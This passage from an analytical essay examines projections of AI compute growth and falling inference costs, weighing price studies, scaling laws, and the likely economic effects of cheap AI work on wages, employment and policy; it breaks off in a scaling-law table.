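Much of the difference came from innovations whose benefit grows with scale. The main one was the move from the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ training operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Another was the discovery in 2022 that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Getting the balance right saves more compute in bigger runs. With these effects included, the estimate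 for models trained on about 10²³ operations is 2.23x a year.

This finding conflicts with the report, in which Genewein and colleagues attribute the gains largely to many small changes. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the experiments, says in its summary, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, that the small, scale-independent improvements it tested make up less than 10% of the total. On this account, much of what looks like steady invention came from running a few good ideas on more and more chips.

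In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) uses invented numbers to illustrate the problem with the tenfold figure. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025. In 2026 it trains a better one with 3 × 10²⁵, and the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ to match it. Effective compute has therefore grown tenfold, with 3x from hardware and 3.3x from algorithms. If the company had kept to 10²⁵ operations in 2026, the new algorithms would have been worth only 2.5x. A factor of 1.3 in the tenfold growth therefore existed only because the company improved its algorithms and enlarged its training run together.

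Multiplying the three historical rates still describes the past decade, because researchers measured algorithmic gains while compute was growing about 4x a year. A forecast that lowers only one rate, as the calculation of 7.5x a year did, is harder to justify, because algorithms may also improve more slowly than 3x if chip sales grow at 2.5x. With 2.23x as a rough alternative for algorithms, effective compute would grow 5.6x a year, or 29 million-fold in ten years.

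The evidence for this is still thin. The experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations, so the result for 10²³ is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. They also did not test better data or post-training. Better data could explain a good deal, because developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered and artificially generated text. Epoch AI's post points out that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by scale alone. Davidson also thinks the distortion is small if laboratories compare each new model with one only a few months older, since compute grows little in that time. His argument concerns AI that improves AI, where computing power stays almost fixed, but the same reasoning suggests that a moderate slowdown in hardware would reduce the rate of algorithmic progress only moderately.

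### Money, chips and electricity

Rising investment accounts for almost two fifths of the projected growth and is the factor least likely to last ten years. If spending grew 2.5x a year, annual spending in 2036 would be about 9,500 times today's. If the industry now spends roughly $500 billion a year, its annual spending would pass $120 trillion, roughly the output of the whole world economy, in 2032. By 2036 it would be about forty times that output.

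Parekh (2026), in *‘Bigger than a Breadbox’ in AI. Capex, Gemini & DeepSeek. ARD #170*, discusses a Brookings Institution study that compares AI investment with railroads, canals, highways and electrification, and says that on paper AI spending now exceeds spending on the railroads. Patel expects total AI investment of more than $10 trillion by the end of the decade, and asks whether borrowing on that scale could raise interest rates enough to cause a sovereign debt crisis. If spending starts at $500 billion in 2026, it has to grow about 1.7x a year to total $10 trillion by 2030, which is still slower than the report's rate. This growth is close to the rate implied by recent chip sales, although the match depends on the assumed starting figure.

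Physical supply is the more immediate limit. By January 2026 the world had AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Ten years of growth at 3.75x a year would multiply this by 550,000, giving every person on Earth the equivalent of about a thousand H100s. Chip factories take years to build, and AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which only three companies make in large quantities. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla (2026) found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

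That shortage gives investors a good reason to keep spending, because customers want more than the industry can supply. But the extra money can push up the price of chips as well as their number, so that a dollar buys less computing power than the long-run trend predicts. The first two factors in the report's calculation may therefore work against each other.

Electricity supply is a firmer limit. The chips in The Decoder's count needed more than 10 gigawatts, about twice the consumption of New York City. If computing power grows 3.75x a year and energy efficiency improves 1.5x a year, as quickly as computing per dollar, demand for electricity would grow 2.5x a year. In 2032 it would exceed the world's present average output of about 3,500 gigawatts. At the slower growth in recent chip sales, AI would need around 1,650 gigawatts by 2036, almost half of present world output. Even that would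 require a great many new power stations and transmission lines, which often take longer to plan and connect than a data centre takes to build.

None of these limits rules out several more years of rapid growth. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* projects that by 2030, on current trends, the computing clusters for the largest models will cost over $100 billion, use gigawatts of power and support training runs of about 10²⁹ operations. Epoch AI thinks scaling will probably continue until then, partly because simple extrapolation has worked well for a decade. AI might also speed up economic growth, which would help fund more hardware, but growth of 2.5x a year would soon outpace any plausible economic boom.

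Genewein and colleagues' broader argument does not require investment to keep growing for the whole decade. They say cognitive work would probably still become much cheaper if the trends lasted only another five years, or if their estimates were off by some orders of magnitude. The specific multiples are much more sensitive to such changes, as these combinations show.

| Assumptions | Growth per year | Growth in ten years |
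|---|---|---|
| Tenfold rate throughout | 10x | 10 billion-fold |
| Chip sales at 2.5x, algorithms at 6x | 15x | 580 billion-fold |
| Chip sales at 2.5x, algorithms at 3x | 7.5x | 560 million-fold |
| Investment flat from now, algorithms at 3x | 4.5x | 3.4 million-fold |
| Tenfold for four years, then flat investment and algorithms at 3x | 10x, then 4.5x | 83 million-fold |
| Tenfold for four years, then flat investment and algorithms at 6x | 10x, then 9x | 5.3 billion-fold |

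If investment levels off around 2030, the essay's billion-fold increase in agents would still be possible with algorithms improving 6x a year, but not with 3x. Rapid growth in computing power accompanied the faster rate in the past, and the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues give some reason to doubt that the rate would hold without it.

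## The projected fall in the cost of AI work

Genewein and colleagues project that the cost of running a fixed AI task will fall at least fourfold every year. They use only two of the three rates behind the tenfold figure. They leave out investment because buying more chips lets a company run more copies of a model but doesn't make each copy cheaper to run. Multiplying the 1.5x yearly gain in computing power per dollar by a 3x gain in algorithmic efficiency at inference gives 4.5x, which they round down to 4x. The projection could still hold if the spending boom ended, as long as hardware and algorithms kept improving.

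### The billion-dollar example

The example is a job that needs $1 billion of compute today, roughly what Anthropic spent on computing every nine days in the third quarter of 2026. If the cost falls fourfold each year, the same job would cost about $244,000 after six years, $15,000 after eight and just under $1,000 after ten. The other columns show the job's cost at other rates of decline.

| Years from now | 2x a year | 3x a year | 4x a year | 10x a year |
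|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 | $500 million | $333 million | $250 million | $100 million |
| 2 | $250 million | $111 million | $62.5 million | $10 million |
| 3 | $125 million | $37 million | $15.6 million | $1 million |
| 4 | $62.5 million | $12.3 million | $3.9 million | $100,000 |
| 5 | $31.3 million | $4.1 million | $977,000 | $10,000 |
| 6 | $15.6 million | $1.4 million | $244,000 | $1,000 |
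| 7 | $7.8 million | $457,000 | $61,000 | $100 |
| 8 | $3.9 million | $152,000 | $15,300 | $10 |
| 9 | $2 million | $50,800 | $3,800 | $1 |
| 10 | $977,000 | $16,900 | $954 | $0.10 |

If the cost falls 3x a year instead of 4x, the job costs almost 18 times as much after ten years. The cost reaches $1,000 after six years at 10x, nearly 13 years at 3x, and 20 years at 2x.

If the cost of AI work fell fourfold every year, it would fall about a million-fold in ten years, and a job that costs $3 million today would cost about $3. Genewein and colleagues imagine that almost anyone could then pay for work that only well-funded organizations can attempt now. One example is translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Another is a search that found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted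 repairs for them.

### The price studies

The 3x figure for inference comes from Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*. They collected archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. This gives the price of the whole test, so a model with a lower price per token does not look cheap if it uses far more tokens. They then estimated how fast the price of a given score fell, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

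The tests were GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), a mock version of the mathematics competition AIME, and SWE-bench Verified (real faults in software projects). The science sample was the largest, with 93 models before the selection, and the software sample was the smallest, with 19. Open models are those whose parameters anyone can download.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall, all models | 90% interval | Yearly fall, open models | 90% interval |
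|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3x | 2.4x to 11.5x | 4.6x | 2.2x to 9.6x |
| Mock AIME | 11.7x | 5.3x to 25.9x | 4.7x | 1.9x to 11.3x |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7x | 0.7x to 32.2x | Too few models | |

The interval for software includes the possibility that prices rose. The data are better for open models on the science test, but even there the cost of the billion-dollar job would fall over ten years to $385,000 at one end of the interval and to 14 cents at the other.

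Gundlach and colleagues reached their 3x by dividing hardware gains out of the open-model price trend. Genewein and colleagues multiply that figure by their own hardware rate, which largely reverses the division, so their 4.5x is close to the 4.6x and 4.7x in the table. Their projection is therefore roughly the recent price trend for open models, extended for ten years. Its agreement with that trend is not separate evidence for the projection, although *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that the inference estimate is close to estimates from pretraining.

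Epoch AI found a faster fall. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess, using data he and Emberson had compiled. Since 2023, that price has fallen about 47% a quarter, or 13x a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report falls of 7x to 10x a year for games and 16x to 19x for mathematics.

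In their main example, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond in January 2025 for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The cost fell 725-fold, or about 90-fold a year, which is far above their average.

Some estimates of the fall are higher still. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* finds that measured costs per task fell thirtyfold in the year to August 2026. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that the price per token of reaching fixed scores fell between 9x and 900x a year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower figures partly to counting the extra tokens that newer models use and to leaving out 2023, when the market was very young.

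### A much slower price index

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a price index for the whole market from 21,024 list prices, using many benchmarks to estimate each model's capability. At constant capability, the price per token fell about 40% a year, or by a factor of 1.7, between January 2025 and July 2026. Other ways of handling errors in the capability estimates gave annual factors between 1.4 and 2.4.

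Models already on sale became only about 7% cheaper a year. Nearly all of the decline came from new models that were more capable than older ones at a similar price. Customers therefore get the fast rates only if they keep switching to the best-value model. The same pattern appears in Gundlach and colleagues' data. When they included every open model with a price, even those that an earlier model had beaten, the fall on GPQA Diamond was only 1.2x a year.

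Most buyers don't use an average model, so the whole-market rate probably understates their savings. For 56 models on one marketplace in 2025, Zhu's index fell 7x a year with models weighted equally and almost 22x with models weighted by usage. But the choice of models does not explain the whole gap with Epoch AI's result. Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above each of two fixed capability levels, and those prices fell only 1.6x and 2.3x a year. The fourfold rate therefore lies between the estimates and is conservative only compared with the benchmark studies.

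### Prices and underlying costs

These studies measure what customers pay, whereas the billion-dollar example concerns the cost of compute. A price can fall because running a model takes fewer chips, or because the seller accepts a smaller profit or a larger loss. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that investors have let AI companies lose large sums, and suspected that the curve would be much flatter if those losses were added to the prices. However, many large customers get discounts from list prices, and if these discounts grew, actual prices fell faster than Zhu's index.

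Open models help separate the two effects. Any company with suitable chips can offer them, so competition should keep their prices near the cost of running them. In the mathematics results, prices for all models fell about 2.5 times as fast as those for open models, and Gundlach and colleagues attribute gaps of this kind largely to competition. But profits cannot keep shrinking for long. If a developer charges three times its costs, cutting the price to cost makes the service three times cheaper only once, which is equivalent to about 1.12x a year over a decade. The open-model rate is therefore a better guide than 13x for a ten-year forecast.

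The cost of compute also includes the chipmaker's profit. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia, which receives most spending on AI hardware, earns a relatively high margin on its chips. Its GB300 delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did in 2016, an improvement of about 1.5x per year. This matches the report's hardware rate, but Nvidia could speed up or slow down the trend by changing its prices.

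### Extending the trend to ten years

Gundlach and colleagues' data cover 19 months, and most of Epoch AI's cover about three years, with rougher evidence back to 2021. No study has followed the price of one level of ability for a decade. Roodman and Bye also found that the fall slows as a level of ability gets older, from 75x a year at first to 4.7x a year two years later. They suggest that the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until competitors catch up. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the price of achieving the highest science scores fell 31x a year, but the price of achieving the lowest fell only 1.7x a year.

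If the price of the billion-dollar job followed Roodman and Bye's curve, with a smooth slowdown, it would likewise fall about 350-fold in two years. Eight more years at 4.7x a year would bring it to about $12. If the rate instead dropped to 1.7x a year after the first two years, the job would cost about $41,000 in year ten. The fourfold projection lies between these results. It depends on old abilities continuing to get cheaper at a pace that nobody has yet observed for long, though it doesn't need the early rates to continue.

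There are technical reasons to expect the fall in cost to slow. Some savings come from distillation and from designs that use only part of a model for each token. Developers can repeat these techniques, but each repetition may save less. Zhu's index did not fall between January and July 2026. This could be a gap between releases, since half of the earlier decline came in just two months and GPT-5.6 Luna came out only around the end of the flat period.

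### Longer reasoning and the price of the frontier

Cheaper tokens do not make AI work much cheaper if each task needs many more of them. According to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning improves models mainly by making them think for longer. Training is a one-time expense for developers, but customers pay for the longer reasoning every time they use the model. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their benchmarks rose between 3x and 18x a year, even as the price per token generally fell. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as many, the better score costs ten times as much as the old one.

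Some frontier tasks are already expensive. In December 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Ord's estimates for 2025 models put GPT-5 at about $13 an hour on tasks that take people 45 minutes and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. They put o3 at up to $350 an hour on tasks at the limit of its ability, half of which it failed. Newer models can do the same tasks for less, but they also attempt much longer ones.

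Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI replied to Ord with results from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which one model matched another's score with far less reasoning. Studies that price a whole test already count the extra tokens, and they still find rapid falls. Ord's argument is strong for new abilities, which often require long reasoning when they first appear, and weaker for old ones. Zhu found no clear fall in the price per completed task, but that test used token counts from the summer of 2026 for every earlier month and included only 14 of the 87 models listed as the cheapest for their ability in Epoch AI's data.

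Genewein and colleagues' projection covers work that today's models can do, which remains useful when better models arrive. CatalystNeuro gives the example of reading every scientific paper on a topic, which requires a good enough model to do a simple job thousands of times. Many buyers, however, may not care how cheap last year's abilities have become. In cybersecurity, for instance, defenders need models as good as their attackers', and Genewein and colleagues accept that cheaper AI could lead both sides to use far more of it. Companies may spend more in total because lower prices make more simple jobs worthwhile, so the projection would be a poor forecast of what anyone will spend on AI.

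### Benchmark scores and real work

A price study can overstate how cheap AI ability has become if models have memorized test answers. A small model that saw the test questions in training may match an expensive model's score without being as good at anything else. Zhu checked nine of the benchmarks that anchor the capability scale and found signs consistent with memorization in six. Leaving out those six hardly changed the ranking of models, but it removed more than half of the estimated price decline under two of Zhu's three methods. Under the third, the estimated decline slowed from 40% to 29% a year.

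So contamination may explain a good part of the measured fall, although prices still declined in every version of Zhu's central estimate. Games offer another check, since memorized answers probably help less in chess than in a fixed set of mathematics questions. Roodman and Bye's slower rate for games could mean that the mathematics results are somewhat inflated, or that developers put more effort into mathematics. Either way, 7x to 10x a year is well above the fourfold projection.

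Finishing a job takes more than getting a good score. A reader named Mira, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, argued that the price of real work should fall much more slowly than 13x a year because it also includes failed attempts, checking and a person who approves the result. Suppose a task costs $100 in compute and $20 in human checking. If the price of compute falls 4x a year, after five years the compute costs about 10 cents, but the task still costs $20.10, about a sixth of the original $120. AI can take over some of the checking, but where a person has to take responsibility for the result, the cost of that person's time limits the savings.

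### Scarce computing power

Compute could also become more expensive as AI becomes more useful. Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. In a shortage, the price of an hour on a chip depends more on what buyers will pay than on what the chip cost to make. Suppose an hour costs $3 and produces work worth $5. If a better model can produce work worth $50 in the same hour, its users can outbid everyone else, and the price could rise towards $50. Anyone who wants the old task done would then have to pay more for the same hour.

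More efficient algorithms don't necessarily prevent this. If they triple the work each chip can do, and buyers want all the extra work at the old price per task, the rent for a chip can also triple. Each task then needs a third as many chip-hours at three times the price, so the user saves nothing.

List prices show little sign of this so far. Models already on sale barely changed in price in the first seven months of 2026. Rents would also have to rise a great deal to stop the projected fall in cost. If costs fall 4x a year, a single tenfold increase in rents would delay the fall by about 20 months, and only a fourfold increase every year would cancel it completely. Rents could keep rising that fast only if chips were put to ever more valuable uses, even as high rents gave manufacturers a strong reason to build more of them.

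Building more takes years and money, though. Leaving out investment therefore makes sense when projecting how much computation a task needs, but less so when projecting the price of that computation. If investment stalled while demand kept growing, the cost of AI work could fall much more slowly than 4x a year, even if hardware and algorithms improved as projected.

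## What cheap cognitive work would do to the economy

Genewein expects a cognitive industrialization that would make AI work a commodity, sold in standard form by many suppliers, like wheat or electricity. Once a task costs only a few dollars and several suppliers can do it about equally well, buyers choose by price. To make switching easy, they describe the work in a standard way, for instance by specifying the input, the format of the result and a test it has to pass. Standard orders give suppliers enough predictable demand to build large data centres, and the larger scale lowers costs further. The work eventually becomes abundant, and people use it for things they would never have hired a professional to do.

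Genewein and colleagues think cheap, wide availability is "highly likely to lead to standardization and exchangeability of suppliers". Low prices alone don't guarantee this. Web search is free to its users, yet one company has dominated it for two decades. Competition among sellers of open models is a better reason to expect interchangeable suppliers. Zhu's price index fell fastest when weighted by usage, which suggests that many buyers switch to cheaper models. But an agent with access to a company's records and permission to act on them is harder to replace than a chatbot, and suppliers have a strong incentive to keep it hard to replace.

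### The comparison with mechanization

Mechanization of physical work often began with simpler tasks. Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson (2026), in *The Commoditization of Labor*, start from Adam Smith's pin factory, where workers divided pin-making into eighteen operations, and describe the same process in fast-food kitchens and warehouses. Warehouse workers, who once had to remember where products were, now follow directions from a handheld device.

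In their model, standardizing tasks raises productivity but also makes workers easier to replace. A firm that can quickly fill a vacancy has less to fear from an employee who threatens to leave, so wages can fall even as output rises. AI could have this effect before it takes over any whole job. A translator who corrects machine drafts, for example, may be easier to replace than one who writes the translation. There is a precedent in early industrial Britain. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker there rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12%.

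The comparison is weaker in other respects. Steam engines replaced muscle, and over the following generations many people moved into jobs that depended on judgement and education. Cognitive machines compete for those same jobs, so it is less clear where displaced workers would go. Industrial machines also spread slowly because manufacturers had to build and deliver each one, whereas copying a trained model requires only spare chips.

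The quality of cognitive work is harder to check than that of manufactured goods, which limits how far buyers can standardize it. An inspector can measure a bolt in seconds, but a second lawyer may need almost as long to check a legal opinion as the first needed to write it. Buyers who cannot judge the result will often pay for a supplier with a good reputation.

### If frontier abilities stopped improving

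Genewein and colleagues say that cognitive industrialization would follow even if the best models never improved, because today's abilities would still become cheaper. They make an exception for contests such as cyber-defence.

The argument about cost holds up well. Gundlach and colleagues measured how fast the cost of a given level of ability falls, and the slowest rate they found was 1.7x a year. Even at that rate, a job that costs $3,000 in compute today would cost about $15 in ten years. A pause in frontier progress might also help adoption, since companies may hesitate to rebuild a process around a model that will be out of date in six months.

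But a cheaper model still makes the same mistakes. If an agent completes a task correctly half the time, ten independent attempts will include at least one success 99.9% of the time. Cheap computing therefore makes the agent reliable if a program can recognize a correct answer. Otherwise, somebody has to read ten answers and decide which one to trust. An agent's attempts are also rarely independent, because it tends to repeat its errors.

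A computer can check most of the report's examples of work that could become cheap, such as proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step, and faster algorithms for multiplying matrices. Another example, finding new uses for existing drugs, still needs laboratory and clinical tests. If AI abilities stopped improving, work that is cheap to test could plausibly become a commodity within a few years, but the rest of office work is much less certain to follow.

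### Tasks that still need people

Genewein and colleagues accept that many tasks may still require humans and become economic bottlenecks. Suppose a job costs $1,000, with $600 going to tasks that AI can take over and $400 to tasks that only people can do. If AI does its part for free, the job still costs $400, so it is only 2.5 times cheaper.

| Share of the original cost that AI does for nothing | New cost of the job | Times cheaper |
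|---|---|---|
| 60% | $400 | 2.5 |
| 80% | $200 | 5 |
| 90% | $100 | 10 |
| 99% | $10 | 100 |

Further cuts in the price of AI soon make little difference. Suppose a job costs $460, with $60 going to AI and $400 to human work. A further millionfold fall in the price of AI would save at most $60, while automating half of the remaining human work would save $200. Genewein and colleagues point out that bottlenecks therefore increase the pressure to automate the work that humans still do.

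The effect on employment depends on how many more jobs customers order at the lower price. If the job used to take ten hours of human work and now takes four, total hours stay the same when orders rise 2.5-fold. Human work falls by a fifth if orders only double and grows by 60% if they quadruple. But the people who gain work may not be the people who lost it, because the remaining tasks can require different skills.

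Software development already has a bottleneck of this kind. Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) reported in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's October meeting, that the company's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as they did in its first four years. If coding used to take 40% of a researcher's time and is now ten times faster, but the rest of the work has not sped up, the researcher finishes projects only about 1.6 times as fast. More code also isn't necessarily more useful software. Anthropic sells the tools that write the code, so it has a commercial interest in reporting large gains.

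### Bottlenecks in a growing economy

Economists say an economy has weak links when more of one task cannot make up for too little of another. A hospital that got all its paperwork done for free would still need nurses. As some tasks get cheaper, a larger share of spending goes to those that stay scarce. In the $1,000 job, human work was 40% of the cost at first, but it is 87% once AI's part costs $60. William Baumol described this effect in the 1960s using the performing arts. A string quartet needs as many players as it did in Beethoven's day, but musicians' wages have to rise as productivity grows elsewhere, so concerts become relatively expensive.

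In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) asks what happens to such bottlenecks after AGI. His growth model separates bottleneck work, which must expand for growth to continue unhindered, from supplementary work, which need not. He assumes that AGI can do all economically valuable work, given enough compute. Because shortages of bottleneck work hold back everything else, the economy eventually uses compute to automate all bottleneck work, though it may leave some supplementary work to people. Output then depends on the sum of compute and labour, and wages approach the value of the compute needed to do the same work.

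As a simplified example, suppose all human labour produces as much as 100 units of compute. With 100 units of compute in use, workers earn half of all income. With 1,000 units they earn about 9%, and with 10,000 about 1%. Their wages do not fall in this example, but almost all the growth goes to the owners of computing power.

Restrepo's AGI is more capable than the report's, which might still be unable to do the tasks that limit growth. Restrepo's results therefore apply to a later stage of the transition than cognitive industrialization, which requires only the abilities AI has today.

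Daron Acemoglu's calculation in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) is a better starting point for AI that leaves many bottlenecks in place. He estimated that AI could affect about 20% of the economy's work, and that automating 23% of this would be worth the cost within ten years and would save about 14% on average. Multiplying the three figures gives a productivity gain of about 0.7% over the decade.

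Cheaper AI mainly raises the second figure, the share of exposed work worth automating. Even if that share reached 100%, the gain would be just under 3%, because the saving on each task would stay the same. Acemoglu took that saving from early experiments in which AI helped people work faster. If AI did the exposed 20% alone at no cost, the economy could make the same output with 80% of the resources, or up to 25% more output with all of them. That would add about 2.3% a year for a decade, a large boost for any rich country. The exposed share comes from a 2023 assessment, and today's agents can presumably do more.

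The economic effect of cognitive industrialization therefore depends much more on how much of each task AI can do than on whether AI gets a thousand or a million times cheaper.

### Adoption, profits and employment so far

Businesses have adopted AI gradually. In a US Census Bureau survey, 3.7% of firms said in September 2023 that they had recently used AI to produce goods or services. The share was about 10% two years later and has risen further since. Surveys of managers show much wider use, partly because they count AI use in any part of an organization. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 88% of respondents said their organization regularly used AI, but only 39% reported any effect on operating profit, and most of those put the effect below 5%.

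Gains on individual tasks can be much larger. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that customer-support workers with an AI assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour, and that less experienced workers improved the most. Gains across whole occupations have been harder to find. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in eleven exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. Users of AI chatbots reported saving about 3% of their time. Two years after ChatGPT appeared, Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out average effects on earnings or hours of more than about 2%.

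The signs of change are stronger among younger workers. Using American payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations had no such decline. Rising interest rates and a slump in technology hiring could explain part of the result, although the researchers tried to control for changes that affected whole firms.

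The online freelance market provides a more direct test of commoditization. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, who followed 49,610 freelancers and about 2.3 million contracts on the platform Upwork between January 2021 and March 2026. In the job categories most exposed to language models, demand fell by about 7% after ChatGPT's release. Education, work history, client ratings and other signs of skill together became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while the freelancer's hourly rate became more useful. Demand also moved towards cheaper workers.

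We would expect this pattern under cognitive industrialization, since buyers of a commodity care more about its price than about who made it. But AI also helps everyone write a polished profile, so the pattern could also arise because clients trust profiles less, even if they value skill as much as before. This second explanation is less convincing for client ratings and past jobs, which are harder to improve with a chatbot. Under either explanation, the changes are small for a market where clients can try a new supplier without reorganizing a company.

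### Why the measured effects are still modest

Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, has described the wider economy as "almost remarkably unchanged" despite exponential gains in what agents can do. *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) attributes part of this gap to benchmarks, most of which test how well one agent does a task. Economic output, however, comes from organizations, which have to divide work and combine the results. The paper therefore distinguishes competence, meaning skill at individual tasks, from coordination, the ability of agents to work together.

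Imas and colleagues build on Ronald Coase's 1937 theory of the firm. Companies hire employees because finding and paying a contractor for every task is costly. But managing employees becomes more costly as a company grows, which limits its size. Imas and colleagues argue that AI agents that coordinate well enough could break that limit and produce an economy very different from today's. They expect wages to change before employment or market structure does. On this view, steady employment figures are weak evidence that AI is having no effect, and researchers should watch pay more closely.

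The history of electricity suggests a slower cause. In 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and the large rise in productivity came only in the 1920s. At first, owners used one large motor to turn the same central shaft that a steam engine had driven. The gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. A company that uses AI to write reports faster, but still sends each one through the same five approvals, may be at a similar stage.

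Much of the evidence is also old for such a fast-changing technology. The Danish data end in 2024, when most people used AI as a chatbot and few used agents that could work for hours. National statistics also miss some benefits, such as better free answers to people's questions. The evidence could therefore miss a fair amount of change, but it probably wouldn't miss a transformation of the whole economy.

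### AI as a normal technology

"What comes after AGI?" mentions an alternative in which AGI is a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, arriving slowly enough for societies to adapt. The phrase comes from a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect larger effects than this summary suggests, since they also count electricity as a normal technology, but they expect those effects to take decades.

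Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products from them, and adopting those products. Each stage has its own limits. A model can improve in months, but a hospital needs trained staff, rules about who is responsible for errors, and evidence that a product works with its patients. They point out that many organizations still rely on simple, decades-old statistical methods in safety-critical work. They also expect people to move towards specifying and supervising what AI does, much as factory workers came to supervise machines.

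Falling compute costs are consistent with this view, since they are a small part of what delays a hospital in adopting AI. Cognitive industrialization and slow diffusion could happen together, with very cheap AI work available everywhere and most institutions using little of it for years. Competition is the main reason to expect faster change. A new company can organize itself around AI agents from the start, and if it offers the same service at half the price, older companies have to adapt or lose customers. This should happen first in software and other lightly regulated services. Licensing and legal liability would protect many jobs in medicine, law and government for much longer.

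Clark, by contrast, told the IMF meeting that science as a whole would speed up within years, citing advances in mathematics, biology and laboratory automation. These advances are good evidence of what AI can do but weak evidence of how quickly institutions will use it.

### Economic policy for an uncertain pace

Policymakers have to prepare without knowing which view is right. In *Economic Policy for AGI*, Jacobs and Imas (2026) judge eleven policies by what each would do for people's welfare and resilience, and by whether it would preserve people's agency and democratic power. A government programme that kept everyone fed but left citizens with no influence over the economy would do well on the first test and badly on the second. They also consider whether each policy would last across different scenarios and how feasible it is to introduce.

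*Economic Policy for AGI*, a Google DeepMind research paper, assesses twenty-four labour, welfare and tax measures in scenarios ranging from mild disruption to an economy that no longer needs human labour. It recommends phasing in a "least regret" strategy centred on a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy. The assessment used an automated method with multiple agents, so the ranking of the measures depends partly on how well those agents judge policy.

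A negative income tax pays people with low earnings and reduces the payment as they earn more. If the government guarantees $15,000 a year and withdraws 50 cents for each dollar earned, someone with no earnings receives $15,000, someone who earns $20,000 receives $5,000, and payments stop at $30,000. If AI cuts a worker's pay from $40,000 to $20,000, the payments start without a new law or proof that AI was the cause. If AI spreads slowly and wages hold up, few people qualify and the scheme costs little.

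Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, writing about public finance, compare four macroeconomic scenarios for AI and similarly conclude that policies that work across different outcomes would be especially valuable. A negative income tax meets that standard on spending but not necessarily on revenue. In the United States, individual income and payroll taxes supply more than four fifths of federal revenue, and most of that comes from work. If labour's share of income shrank as it does in Restrepo's model, payments would rise just as their main source of funding declined. The government would then have to raise much more from profits, capital or computing power, which can move abroad more easily than workers can.

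## First path: larger models and more data

The first path in Genewein's essay continues what has worked for the past decade. Developers train larger models on more data and, more recently, let them reason for longer before they answer. Genewein and colleagues think developers could raise effective compute and model size by a few more orders of magnitude in the coming years. This is the only path with a record long enough to fit a forecast to. That record shows that more computation reliably makes models better at predicting text, but it is weaker evidence about which abilities follow or whether there is enough data to continue.

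### A scaling law and its diminishing returns

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's performance to its size, data and compute. The best-known one dates from 2022, when Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the *loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all tokens. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain with an infinite model and infinite data, because nobody can fully predict what people write. The other two terms are the penalties for a finite model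 and finite data.

A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Its penalties are 0.074 and 0.094, so its loss is 1.858. The best use of ten times the compute is to enlarge both the model and the data by a factor of about 3.16, which reduces the penalties to 0.050 and 0.068 and the loss to 1.808. The last column of the table converts each loss into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model gives to the correct token.

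| Training operations | Loss | Gain from the last tenfold increase | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²⁴ | 1.858 | | 15.6% |
| 6 × 10²⁵ | 1.808 | 0.050 | 16.4% |
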